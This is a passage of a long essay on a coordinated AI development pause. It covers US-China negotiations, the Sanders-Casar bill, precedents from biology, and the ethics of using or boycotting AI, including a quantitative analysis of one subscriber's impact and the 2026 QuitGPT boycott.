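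Inspection is another obstacle. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a state's weaknesses. Gan's model counts only the resources that inspection uses, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is. American leaders may also think they have more to lose than to gain from an agreement, since they are ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

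### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it has no legal force.

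The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on talks than on limits. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether the incident channel was working.

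Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

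On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for him, but says nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. A deal between two countries is compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules. But neither leader has publicly proposed limiting training, and Xi asked for coordination rather than a halt.

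An incident channel would be useful even without limits, because it could help one government convince the other that a runaway AI agent was not a deliberate attack. In a pause, it might also speed up the response to a suspected violation. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. But the channel would not reveal deliberate cheating if it relied on each side to report its own incidents.

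The Sanders and Casar bill, a much stricter measure before Congress, also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. People could presumably keep using released models, but companies couldn't improve them.

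According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, and both versions remained in committee. Its prospects have since improved somewhat. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. But many Democrats may not support it, and Trump could veto it, in which case an override would take two-thirds of each chamber.

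### Three earlier cases of restraint in biology

The recombinant DNA halt began in July 1974, when biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the halt with containment rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as experience reduced fears about the research.

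This is the most successful of the three cases, but it worked among academics who depended on public funding and the respect of their peers. Homeland Security Newswire points out that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. During the same decade, the Soviet Union secretly built a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, although in 1972 it had signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspectors.

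The halt in US funding for some gain-of-function research, the virus experiments mentioned earlier, lasted from October 2014 until December 2017, when officials introduced a system for reviewing each proposal. It applied only to researchers who took federal money, so work could continue elsewhere, and officials let some projects resume early. In May 2025 Trump ordered another halt in funding while his administration wrote a new policy. A government can evidently pause research it pays for, but officials had not settled when the work was safe enough after three years of deliberation. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so cutting off public money would barely affect them.

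Mirror life is the closest case to a ban on superintelligence, because neither exists yet. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such a cell, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Funders and laboratories have broadly supported them. Holding back has been easy so far because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and offered few benefits that safer research could not provide, whereas companies expect to earn enormous sums from stronger AI within months.

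Together, these cases suggest that a pause can hold if it starts early, covers a narrow activity and is later replaced by agreed safety rules. They give little reason to expect one to hold during a commercial race between two powerful states.

### Who would lift a pause?

The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. This condition is easier to check than a scientific consensus on safety, but it depends on the department's readiness rather than the safety of AI. A president could shorten the pause by rushing the rules through, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The ban on superintelligence would remain until Congress repealed it.

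An international pause would also need a rule for ending early if a country cheated. In Gan's model, the threat to restart deters cheating, so it has to be credible. It is credible with his chosen payoffs, because a country gets 1 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. But with the much higher risks from his simulations, restarting is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The threat then becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. The more dangerous both countries think a race would be, the less either can rely on threatening to resume it. Penalties that don't involve building AI, such as sanctions or cutting off chip supplies, would be more credible.

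Either government could probably end the pause, whatever the treaty says about safety, because arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. Unlike secret cheating, withdrawing from an AI treaty with notice would at least give the other country time to prepare.

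A treaty could apply the fixed end date recommended earlier by lasting for a short term, perhaps six months, unless both governments renewed it. Before each renewal, inspectors would report whether they could still detect a secret programme before it produced a useful advantage, and safety researchers would report what they had learned. If the governments decided to resume development, they could raise the limit in steps to reduce the overhang. Either government could end the pause by declining to renew it, so the pause would last only as long as the less worried government still wanted it.

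## Why would someone stop using AI only if a pause were enacted?

Somebody who favours a pause might use AI every day and promise to give it up only when a pause begins. The reasoning resembles that of a company that will stop only if its rivals do:

1. The leading developers should pause together.
2. If I stopped using AI now, I would lose a useful tool and change almost nothing.
3. If we all stopped together, the result would be worth what each of us gave up.
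4. I will therefore use AI now and stop when a pause is enacted.

For someone who counts everybody's interests equally, the third step holds only if people do far more good by stopping together than the sum of what each would do by stopping alone. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to one user, whose stopping would do the world 1 unit of good. If a million users stopped and did exactly a million times as much good, they would give up 10 million units to achieve 1 million, the same ratio as for one user. Stopping together would have to do more than ten times that much good to be worthwhile. A coordinated pause plausibly has such an effect among developers, because rivals soon overtake a company that stops alone. It is less obvious that users stopping together would have a similar effect, since most proposed pauses would restrict training and leave chatbots available.

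Clear first-person statements of the whole position are hard to find. Brendan Long comes closest, in the LessWrong discussion *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*. He uses ChatGPT and thinks even paying for it does no harm, because OpenAI could easily sell more shares if it needed money. But he says he "might feel differently" if he belonged to a coalition large enough for its boycott to be noticeable. His condition is therefore a large boycott rather than a pause, and either could happen without the other.

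Other users have stopped for reasons that didn't depend on what anyone else would do. In *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, one person describes cancelling ChatGPT after safety researchers left OpenAI. The user had assumed that the company couldn't be too bad if well-informed people with similar worries still worked there.

### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to refuse AI now. *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026) describes a blogger's practice of turning off every AI feature that can be turned off and avoiding the rest. The blogger doesn't criticise people who use AI, and even helps people use AI tools at work. The reasons given for refusing include lost skills, artists' livelihoods and the power of large companies. A halt to training would leave most of these problems in place, so people who refuse for these reasons don't need to wait for a pause. Alexei, another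 participant in Long's discussion, refuses because of the long-term danger. He accepts that one subscriber makes little difference, but says that refusing is all the leverage a consumer has.

Critics think refusing to use AI wastes effort. Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that individual abstention draws attention away from the systems that cause the harm. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks abstaining is enough, though a person can both abstain and campaign.

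Using AI without paying is a milder choice, and a common one. Michigan Public (2026) reports that only about 3 per cent of American households were paying for AI in February, according to the Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions. Many people therefore give up little by not paying. Free use can still help a company, which may learn from users' conversations. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, whose writer cancelled over OpenAI's treatment of safety, suggests that this data might be worth more to the company than the subscription.

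In *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, a PauseAI sympathiser suggests using only old models to avoid creating demand for new ones. One reply welcomed the idea because older models are less efficient and would waste the companies' computing power. But someone who uses an old model on the company's website is still its customer. Running an open-weight model on their own computer would deprive the company of both the money and the data.

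Some people keep paying for AI but switch companies. The QuitGPT campaign of February 2026 asked people to leave ChatGPT for a rival, partly because OpenAI's president had donated $25 million to a pro-Trump political group. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* cites the campaign's claims of 700,000 participants and, later, 1.2 million. Switching is very easy for users and might push one company to reform, but if the new supplier is also a frontier developer, their money still funds frontier development.

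Others donate to offset their payments. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* describes its writer's plan to give $1 to AI safety for every dollar spent on a Claude subscription. It estimates that offsetting each dollar takes 87 cents on average, but the median is only 6 cents. The average is higher because there is a small chance that a subscription does much more harm than expected. The estimate depends on the cost of offsetting all the harm AI companies do, which the writer admits having "no clue" about. Some people reject offsetting altogether, comparing it to eating factory-farmed meat and donating to an animal charity.

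Campaigners have another reason to use AI because it may help them win a pause. Someone who replied to the cancellation post said ChatGPT greatly increased their team's productivity. Another pointed out that the people who do most against climate change still take international flights, but concluded that it might be right to use GPT for work but not for entertainment. This justification covers only uses that help the campaign. It gives the conditional position some support because it would weaken once a pause was in place, although campaigners would still have to defend the pause.

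Thomas Kwa, also in Long's discussion, would use chatbots and feel fine about it. They make him several per cent more productive, more than a billion people use them, and he thinks a boycott is neither feasible nor a good way to help the world.

A small LessWrong poll in August 2025 found a similar mixture of views. About 30 people voted for or against each of a long list of statements. According to the organiser's summary in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, voters agreed fairly strongly it was acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in it. Of the policies, a global pause starting immediately had the most support. A pause by one country had "near zero" support, which probably means votes for and against it roughly cancelled out.

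People chose whether to vote, and the organiser warned that this could bias the result considerably, so the poll is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. It does show that some people who favour a joint pause see nothing wrong with paying for AI, but the organiser did not ask whether they would stop once a pause began. It is also reasonable to distinguish paying from investing, because a customer wants the service that exists today, whereas an investor profits if the company grows and so has a financial reason to oppose a pause.

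### Is it hypocritical?

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* lets members use AI for research and for developing ideas, but tells them not to publish its output as their own, because people could "easily" label them as hypocrites. This rule protects the campaign's reputation but doesn't settle whether members who use AI are hypocrites. Critics who call them that may mean that their conduct contradicts their beliefs, that they help companies do harm, or that they benefit from other people's sacrifices.

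Using a chatbot is compatible with believing that developers should stop training stronger models together, though it would be inconsistent to tell other people to give up chatbots while keeping one's own. The cancellation post points out that people worried about extinction often multiply a tiny chance of preventing it by an enormous number of lives. If they reason this way when choosing a career or a charity, they can't consistently ignore the tiny chance that their $20 a month contributes to a catastrophe. To justify keeping the subscription, they need another reason, such as the good they do with the tool or evidence that the payment has no effect.

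Supporting a rule does not generally oblige a person to follow it before it exists. In 2011 the investor Warren Buffett asked Congress to tax very rich people more, and critics told him to send the Treasury a cheque. A cheque would have paid for some public services, but Buffett was asking for a rule that would raise far more money and share the burden. Following some rules early would be absurd. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, and a supporter who switched in August would have risked a crash.

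How much early compliance matters depends on how much good it does and how much sacrifice it requires. Giving up AI early is more like Buffett's cheque, since it might do a little good but requires some sacrifice. The comparison also favours the critic, because Buffett wanted a tax he would have to pay, while most supporters of a pause want a rule for developers that would not require users to stop anything.

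Climate change is the closest comparison. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that he could find no principle that made it wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday, but he thought people did have a duty to get their governments to act. A New York Times advice columnist, quoted by Big Medium, similarly told a reader with moral objections to AI to use it in limited ways and put the outrage into organised political action. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* also calls it "righteous but ineffective" to refuse AI and tell others to do the same, but does not accept one person's small effect as an excuse for doing nothing.

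The charge of complicity is more serious. *AI's chicken sandwich problem* compares AI to a sandwich from Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain whose politics the writer opposes. The sandwich is harmless, but the writer still won't give the company money.

Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, distinguishes more sharply between using a model and giving the industry power. He thinks it is wrong to cause even a small harm, but doubts that a subscription causes any. Investors and lenders pay for most of the industry, he says, and many subscriptions cost the companies more than they bring in. He worries more about people who use or promote AI uncritically, because they lend credibility to the industry's claims. He still largely refuses to pay for AI, mainly on principle.

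Bowman probably underestimates what subscribers contribute. As someone replied to the cancellation post, investors put money into AI companies because they expect customers to pay later. If everybody used the free version, investors would be much less enthusiastic. Each paying customer therefore bears a small part of the responsibility, even if the company loses money on that customer today.

Some people object to using AI regardless of what effect their use has. The person who opened Long's discussion imagined an excellent restaurant whose owner killed your family and got away with it. Most people would refuse to eat there even if their refusal changed nothing. Kwa replied that ChatGPT's developers were reckless rather than malicious, but most people would probably still avoid the restaurant if its owner had killed their family through recklessness.

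People who feel complicit when they use AI have a reason to stop now, even if their stopping changes nothing. A pause would weaken that reason, because it would mean that the companies had started to behave better. Complicity therefore can't easily justify waiting for a pause before stopping.

People free-ride when they benefit from a joint effort without contributing to it. The fact that some users want a pause does not by itself create such an effort among users. A person who hoped QuitGPT would succeed but kept paying for ChatGPT would be free-riding on the people who left. So would someone who secretly kept using AI after a pause had required everybody to stop, which the conditional user promises not to do. Today the accusation best fits a person who says only collective action can work but leaves all of it to others.

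### Can a company use the same excuse?

A crowd in the "low hundreds", according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in San Francisco on 11 July 2026. They wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did so. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, saying similarly that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If users may wait for others to stop before they give up AI, it seems unfair to blame Anthropic for waiting for other developers to pause.

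The two cases differ most in what each party could do to bring an agreement about.

| | One user | A leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of stopping alone | A very small loss of revenue for the developer | A delay to the frontier of at most the company's lead, probably a few months |
| Whether others fill the gap | Mostly not | Rivals gain its customers and perhaps its researchers |
| Power to start an agreement | Can vote, campaign or join a boycott | Can propose terms to a few rivals, admit inspectors and lobby governments |

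An AI company would have a much larger effect by stopping development than a user would by stopping use, but it would also lose far more. The user gives up some convenience or productivity, while the company might give up billions of dollars and its place in the market. One could reasonably ask the company to make a larger sacrifice for a larger effect, but the difference in effect alone doesn't settle the question.

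The argument that others would fill the gap is stronger for a company than for a user. If a company stops, its customers can move to a rival, which then has more money for training, so the company can say with some justification that others would undo much of its sacrifice. Nobody takes out a new subscription because a user has cancelled, so that revenue is lost.

The excuse doesn't free a frontier company from trying to start an agreement, because the company has only a handful of rivals to negotiate with, while an ordinary user can't negotiate with hundreds of millions of other users. The company also creates the danger and earns money from it, so it has a stronger duty to act than its customers do.

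The argument that "my stopping changes nothing" can therefore excuse a company from pausing alone indefinitely, but not from publishing precise terms, preparing for inspection or supporting a law that would also bind its rivals. Employees fall somewhere between companies and subscribers. A senior researcher may be hard to replace and can influence company policy, so the excuse is weaker for them than for a subscriber.

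### Why stop after training has stopped?

Someone who would stop using AI only if a pause were enacted seems to have a stronger reason to stop before one. The main harm in paying for AI is that the money directly helps a company build something more dangerous, and during a pause the money mostly couldn't do that. The user would also lose as much by giving up AI during a pause as before it. For example, a lawyer whose competitors all kept their chatbots would still be at a disadvantage without one.

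People who call for a pause generally don't ask users to stop using AI. PauseAI wrote in an early version of its FAQ that it did not consider the models of that time an existential threat. Sloan writes that the July march was not a call to outlaw language models, and that existing ones could keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. A user may still have reasons to stop.

The first possible reason is that revenue could fund a restart by paying for the stockpile of chips described earlier. In the offset model, a dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a typical start-up's valuation, and AI companies might raise 5 to 20 per cent of their valuation from investors, so each dollar of revenue would give them 35 cents to $1.40 more to spend. Investors would probably pay less for each dollar of revenue if the company couldn't train new models, which would reduce that amount. The extra money would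 matter most if the pause stopped only training and ended abruptly.

A mass promise to stop using AI once developers pause could also make a pause less likely, because it would in effect threaten them with lost revenue for pausing. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer's payoff is 3 if both pause and 2 if it races alone, and it should pause if it is at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will. If users leave both developers once they pause, and this lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5, pausing together is worth only 2.5 and each needs to be about 67 per cent confident. If the loss is more than 1, racing alone is worth more than pausing together, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

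A second reason could be that using AI helps AI research. It does when a company uses its own models to invent better algorithms, or when an outside researcher does the same. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter hardly helps, except that the company may learn from the conversation. If the pause allowed internal research to continue, customers who left might even free up chips for it. A user who worried about helping research could refuse to let the company train on their conversations and avoid using AI for AI research, without giving up AI entirely.

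Fairness might be a third reason. Some employees would lose their jobs in a pause, and some patients would wait longer for treatments. A supporter of the pause might feel that they should give up something too. That motive is honourable, but cancelling a chatbot subscription wouldn't help those patients. The supporter would do more good by donating to medical research or supporting compensation for the people who lost most.

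The strongest reason is that the pause itself might cover the use of AI. Bell, a blogger who favours bans on AI in particular sectors or altogether, argues that a ban frees people from competitive pressure to use it. If no lawyer could use AI to write legal briefs, a lawyer who worked without it would no longer be at a disadvantage. Each person would then lose less by stopping. Stopping would also be part of the agreement and required by law, so a promise to stop would mostly be a promise to obey the law. The promise would still matter, because inspectors could hardly find every small model on every home computer.

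A pause might also give users new information. If governments halted development because an existing model had proved dangerous, its users would have good reason to stop using it. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposed scheme for coordinated pausing, developers would restrict access to similar models anyway. But the users' reason for stopping would be the danger, so they should stop when they learn of it, even if no pause follows.

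| What is enacted | Does a promise to stop using AI at that point make sense? |
|---|---|
| A slowdown | No. Development continues, so the case for stopping is much the same as before. |
| A short halt to large training runs | Not for use. There is some case for not paying if the company is stockpiling chips for a restart. |
| A halt after an existing model proves dangerous | Yes, for that model and similar ones. |
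| A long ban on stronger models that leaves existing ones in use | Generally no, unless the user is helping AI research. |
| A hardwired pause that replaces training chips with inference-only chips | No. Customers would help pay for the new chips. |
| A pause that also restricts use | Yes. Everybody's compliance is part of what makes it work. |

The promise also makes sense if the person is really waiting for a large boycott, as Long seems to be. In that case the promise should depend on how many people take part. The boycott would also do more good before a pause than after one, since its purpose would be to pressure companies that were still racing.

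Someone who wants their use of AI to support an ordinary pause could instead promise to leave any company that broke it and not to use models trained in violation of it. Companies that complied would keep their customers, and a company would profit less from continuing development while others paused. The person could also keep using existing models, which most supporters of a pause already intend to allow.

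## Does one person's refusal to use AI change anything?

Anyone who waits for a pause before giving up AI is assuming that using it in the meantime does little harm. One person's refusal is too small to notice in a company's accounts, but a very small share of a very large harm might still be worth avoiding.

### How use helps a developer

Customers' money helps pay for training new models. Having many users also helps a company attract investors, who pay for much of its computing power. Conversations can become training data, and each person who uses AI openly makes it seem more normal to others.

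| Route | Paying user | Free user | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $240 a year on a $20 monthly plan | None, apart from advertising | Often thousands or millions of dollars a year |
| User numbers | One user and one subscriber | One user | Many users, and a name that may impress investors |
| Training data | Conversations, unless the user opts out | Conversations, unless the user opts out | Usually none, under standard business terms |
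| Social example | Friends and colleagues | Friends and colleagues | Staff, suppliers and competitors |

Revenue is the easiest of these to measure. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, a figure the company had not confirmed. One subscriber's share is

$240 ÷ $70,000,000,000 ≈ 3.4 billionths.

At that rate, OpenAI takes in $240 about every tenth of a second. If it spent all of one subscriber's $240 on training, at an illustrative $2.40 for an hour's use of one chip, it would get 100 chip-hours. A training run on 100,000 chips, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would use those up in 3.6 seconds. The real contribution is smaller because part of the money pays for answering the subscriber's own requests. A very heavy user's requests might even cost more than $240 to answer, in which case cancelling would save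 the company money.

Investors could increase the effect. The offset model in the previous section implies that each dollar of revenue brings in another 35 cents to $1.40 in investment, so the subscription would be worth $324 to $576 a year to OpenAI. That is still less than a hundred-millionth of its revenue.

Free users cost money to serve, so the company saves money when one leaves, unless advertisements shown to that user bring in more than they cost. The company claims more than 900 million weekly users, according to QOSHE's *A ChatGPT boycott push has sent Anthropic’s Claude soaring* (2026), so it loses about one billionth of them. It probably loses an even smaller fraction of its data's value, since one more ordinary conversation resembles millions that it already has.

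A business customer can have far more effect. A firm that buys accounts for 2,000 employees at, say, $25 a month pays $600,000 a year, as much as 2,500 personal subscribers. The person who negotiates that contract has more influence than any employee who uses the AI. An employee who leaves an account unused doesn't reduce what the firm pays until it buys fewer accounts, but if the firm pays per request, using AI less lowers the bill immediately.

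Setting an example could multiply all these effects. If each person who quits persuades *r* others on average, and each of them persuades *r* more, the total number who quit is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. If one in five quitters persuades one other person, each original quitter leads to a total of 1.25 people quitting, including themselves. If one in two does, the total is 2. Someone who quits without telling anyone persuades nobody, but a famous writer might persuade thousands, and their example would then matter much more than their own cancelled subscription.

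### Can such a small effect make an act wrong?

In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) reaches the conclusion about Sunday driving mentioned in the previous section by testing one moral principle after another. The most obvious is that people must not cause harm, but he argues that his drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which would be just as bad if he stayed at home.

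He accepts that an act can cause harm without being necessary for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. Someone who joins them still helps to cause the death. But that person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. Neither is true of someone who goes for a Sunday drive or asks a chatbot for a recipe, so his argument carries over to AI fairly easily.

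In *It's Not My Fault* he limits his conclusion to obligation, allowing that it may be morally better not to waste petrol and that people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) later defended the position in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* against several objections, including the claim that such a drive does more harm than good on average.

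The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the best-known case for counting the average. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but each time sales reach another 25 the butcher orders a new crate. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The same is true of a crate of any size *N*:

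(1 ÷ *N*) × *N* = 1.

Kagan then corrects a detail, because a purchase can trigger an order without making a difference. If 67 people buy chickens, the 50th purchase triggers an order, but no one's purchase makes a difference, since the next customer would have triggered the order if the 50th hadn't bought a chicken. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, every purchase makes a difference, because with 49 sales the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer. The chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25, since only one total in 25 is a multiple of the crate size.

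If this reasoning applies to AI, a subscriber who provides 3.4 billionths of OpenAI's revenue is responsible for the same fraction of the expected harm from that revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that losing all its revenue for a year would slow OpenAI enough to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 8.2 million lives on average. One subscriber's share is 0.028 lives, equivalent to a 1 in 36 chance of killing somebody.

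Few people would knowingly take that risk for a chatbot. But if an effective health charity can save a life for about $5,000, the subscriber could save as many lives on average by donating $140. The result depends entirely on the invented 0.1, and it reverses for anyone who thinks faster AI would save lives on balance. Still, it shows that the size of the fraction alone can't settle the matter.

Some harms seem to have no threshold. A hundred extra chip-hours would not make a model noticeably more dangerous, nor would the next hundred. Kagan considers a similar case, in which each of 1,000 people can flip a switch that imperceptibly increases the electric current through a torture victim. He argues that the case is impossible as described. The victim would report no pain with no switches flipped and terrible pain with all 1,000 flipped, so the report must change at some switch, and that switch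 makes a perceptible difference. By the same reasoning, some addition to a training budget must matter, even if nobody can say which. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has disputed this part of Kagan's argument.

### When companies absorb the change

Kagan's calculation assumes that the buyer has no special information about where the threshold is. If a customer knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the 67th purchase would have an expected effect of zero.

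Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually have good reason to think one purchase won't change production. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour as fuel. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that sales won't come to exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically no extra printing. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack, because shops always have some meat left over and ranchers barely respond to a one-cent change in the price of cattle.

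But information about the threshold can also raise the estimate. Suppose Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion. If 15,000 sales triggered the larger print run instead, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250. Since the larger run adds 5,000 shirts, one purchase would then lead to about four extra shirts on average. Budolfson's objection is a good reason to find out how close a company is to changing its plans, but it doesn't justify assuming that customers never affect them.

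Alastair Norcross, who also defends the threshold argument, replies that complex supply chains do not defeat it. The T-shirt example also depends on the unsold shirts going into the neighbour's stove. If Richard kept them to sell the next month, lower sales would leave him with more stock, and he would eventually print fewer.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act is useful only if it could make a difference. For example, many of Hillary Clinton's supporters didn't expect their one vote to decide the election but still thought that voting made some progress towards her victory, and Nefsky thinks they got something right.

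In Nefsky's view, an act can help only if the outcome is still open and could depend partly on whether there are enough such acts. She thinks the resulting duty is "imperfect", a term she takes from Kant. People must do their part enough of the time, but a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong. By that standard, someone could meet the duty by using AI less, without giving it up. However, this approach gives little guidance on how much effort a small contribution justifies, especially if the campaign is very unlikely to succeed.

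### Which view fits an AI company?

Kagan's calculation describes quite well how one customer's decision affects an AI company's bank balance. The subscription fee goes to the developer without passing through a wholesaler, and money left over one month is still there the next. If someone cancels, the company loses $240, minus what it saves on chips and payment fees. Budolfson argues that buying one chicken doesn't benefit the farm, and so doesn't make the buyer complicit. That defence fails for most AI subscriptions, because they do benefit the developer.

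His objection is much stronger when applied to the company's decision about how many chips to buy. Executives commit billions of dollars well in advance, based on the demand they and their investors expect. Their forecasts can easily be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody would revise one, or buy fewer chips, because of a single cancellation.

A large group of customers can have a disproportionate effect on those expectations. Suppose investors expect a company's revenue to double from 100 to 200, but it reaches only 199. Revenue is 0.5 per cent below the forecast, and growth is 99 per cent instead of 100. If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of revenue, its value falls by 0.5 per cent. If they also cut the multiple by 1 per cent because growth was one percentage point lower, its value falls by about 1.5 per cent.

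The effect on training then depends on how easily the company can raise money. If investors are eager, it can replace the lost revenue and train on schedule. If a funding round is close to failing, a fairly small loss could force it to cut back. OpenAI was probably far from that point in late 2026 if the $70 billion figure is right, though high revenue doesn't guarantee it can cover its costs. One subscriber's effect on training was therefore probably well below the average that Kagan's calculation gives, though it would be larger in a funding crisis.

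Nefsky's view is more useful for a boycott with a definite aim, such as getting a company to give up a particular contract. Customers might help bring that about, because the outcome can be undecided and can depend on how many people cancel. The speed of the whole industry depends much more on investors, governments and rival developers, so a subscriber who cancels in the hope of slowing it helps much less, if at all.

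### The 2026 ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the campaign mentioned in the previous section, is the closest thing to a test. It began after public records revealed the $25 million in political donations, half from Greg Brockman and half from his wife. Early on, the organisers said that more than 17,000 people had cancelled or pledged to, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, which called the numbers difficult to verify.

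The campaign grew much larger after a dispute about military use. Farrant (2026) reports in *Cancel ChatGPT* that Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract by refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI. It wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hours after the talks broke down, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions, but it accepted the phrase "any lawful use". QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety.

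The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman helped to drive the boycott, according to VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026). In a Guardian opinion article, *Quit ChatGPT*, he argued that the campaign had the features of a successful boycott. It had a narrow target, as Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026) explains, and it was easy to join. He said the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could switch to a different coffee or beer, and a small act repeated by enough people had a large political effect. He also thought OpenAI was vulnerable, writing in the Irish Examiner's version, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, that the company was on track to lose $14 billion that year and that readers could hasten its decline in ten seconds.

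Bregman compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which targeted one bus company in one city. The comparison is useful for choosing a target but not for predicting the result, because Black passengers made up about three-quarters of Montgomery's riders, whereas 1.5 million people would be only 0.17 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's losses could mean that it couldn't afford to lose customers, but they also show that investors were willing to cover a very large deficit.

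By 2 March the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported a claim of 2.5 million, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* one of four million. These totals include people who only shared a message about the boycott or signed up on the website. If all of the 1.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost

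1,500,000 × $240 = $360 million a year.

| Assumption | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The 17,000 who pledged early on each cancelled a $20 subscription | $4 million | 0.006% |
| One in ten of the 1.5 million did | $36 million | 0.05% |
| All 1.5 million did | $360 million | 0.5% |

The true figure is probably much closer to the middle row than to the last one. Many participants presumably used the free version and had nothing to cancel. The organisers could also have counted some people more than once, for instance once for signing up and again for sharing a post. Some subscribers would have left anyway, and others have probably come back. A few may have cancelled more expensive plans, but it would take a lot of them to offset everyone who paid nothing.

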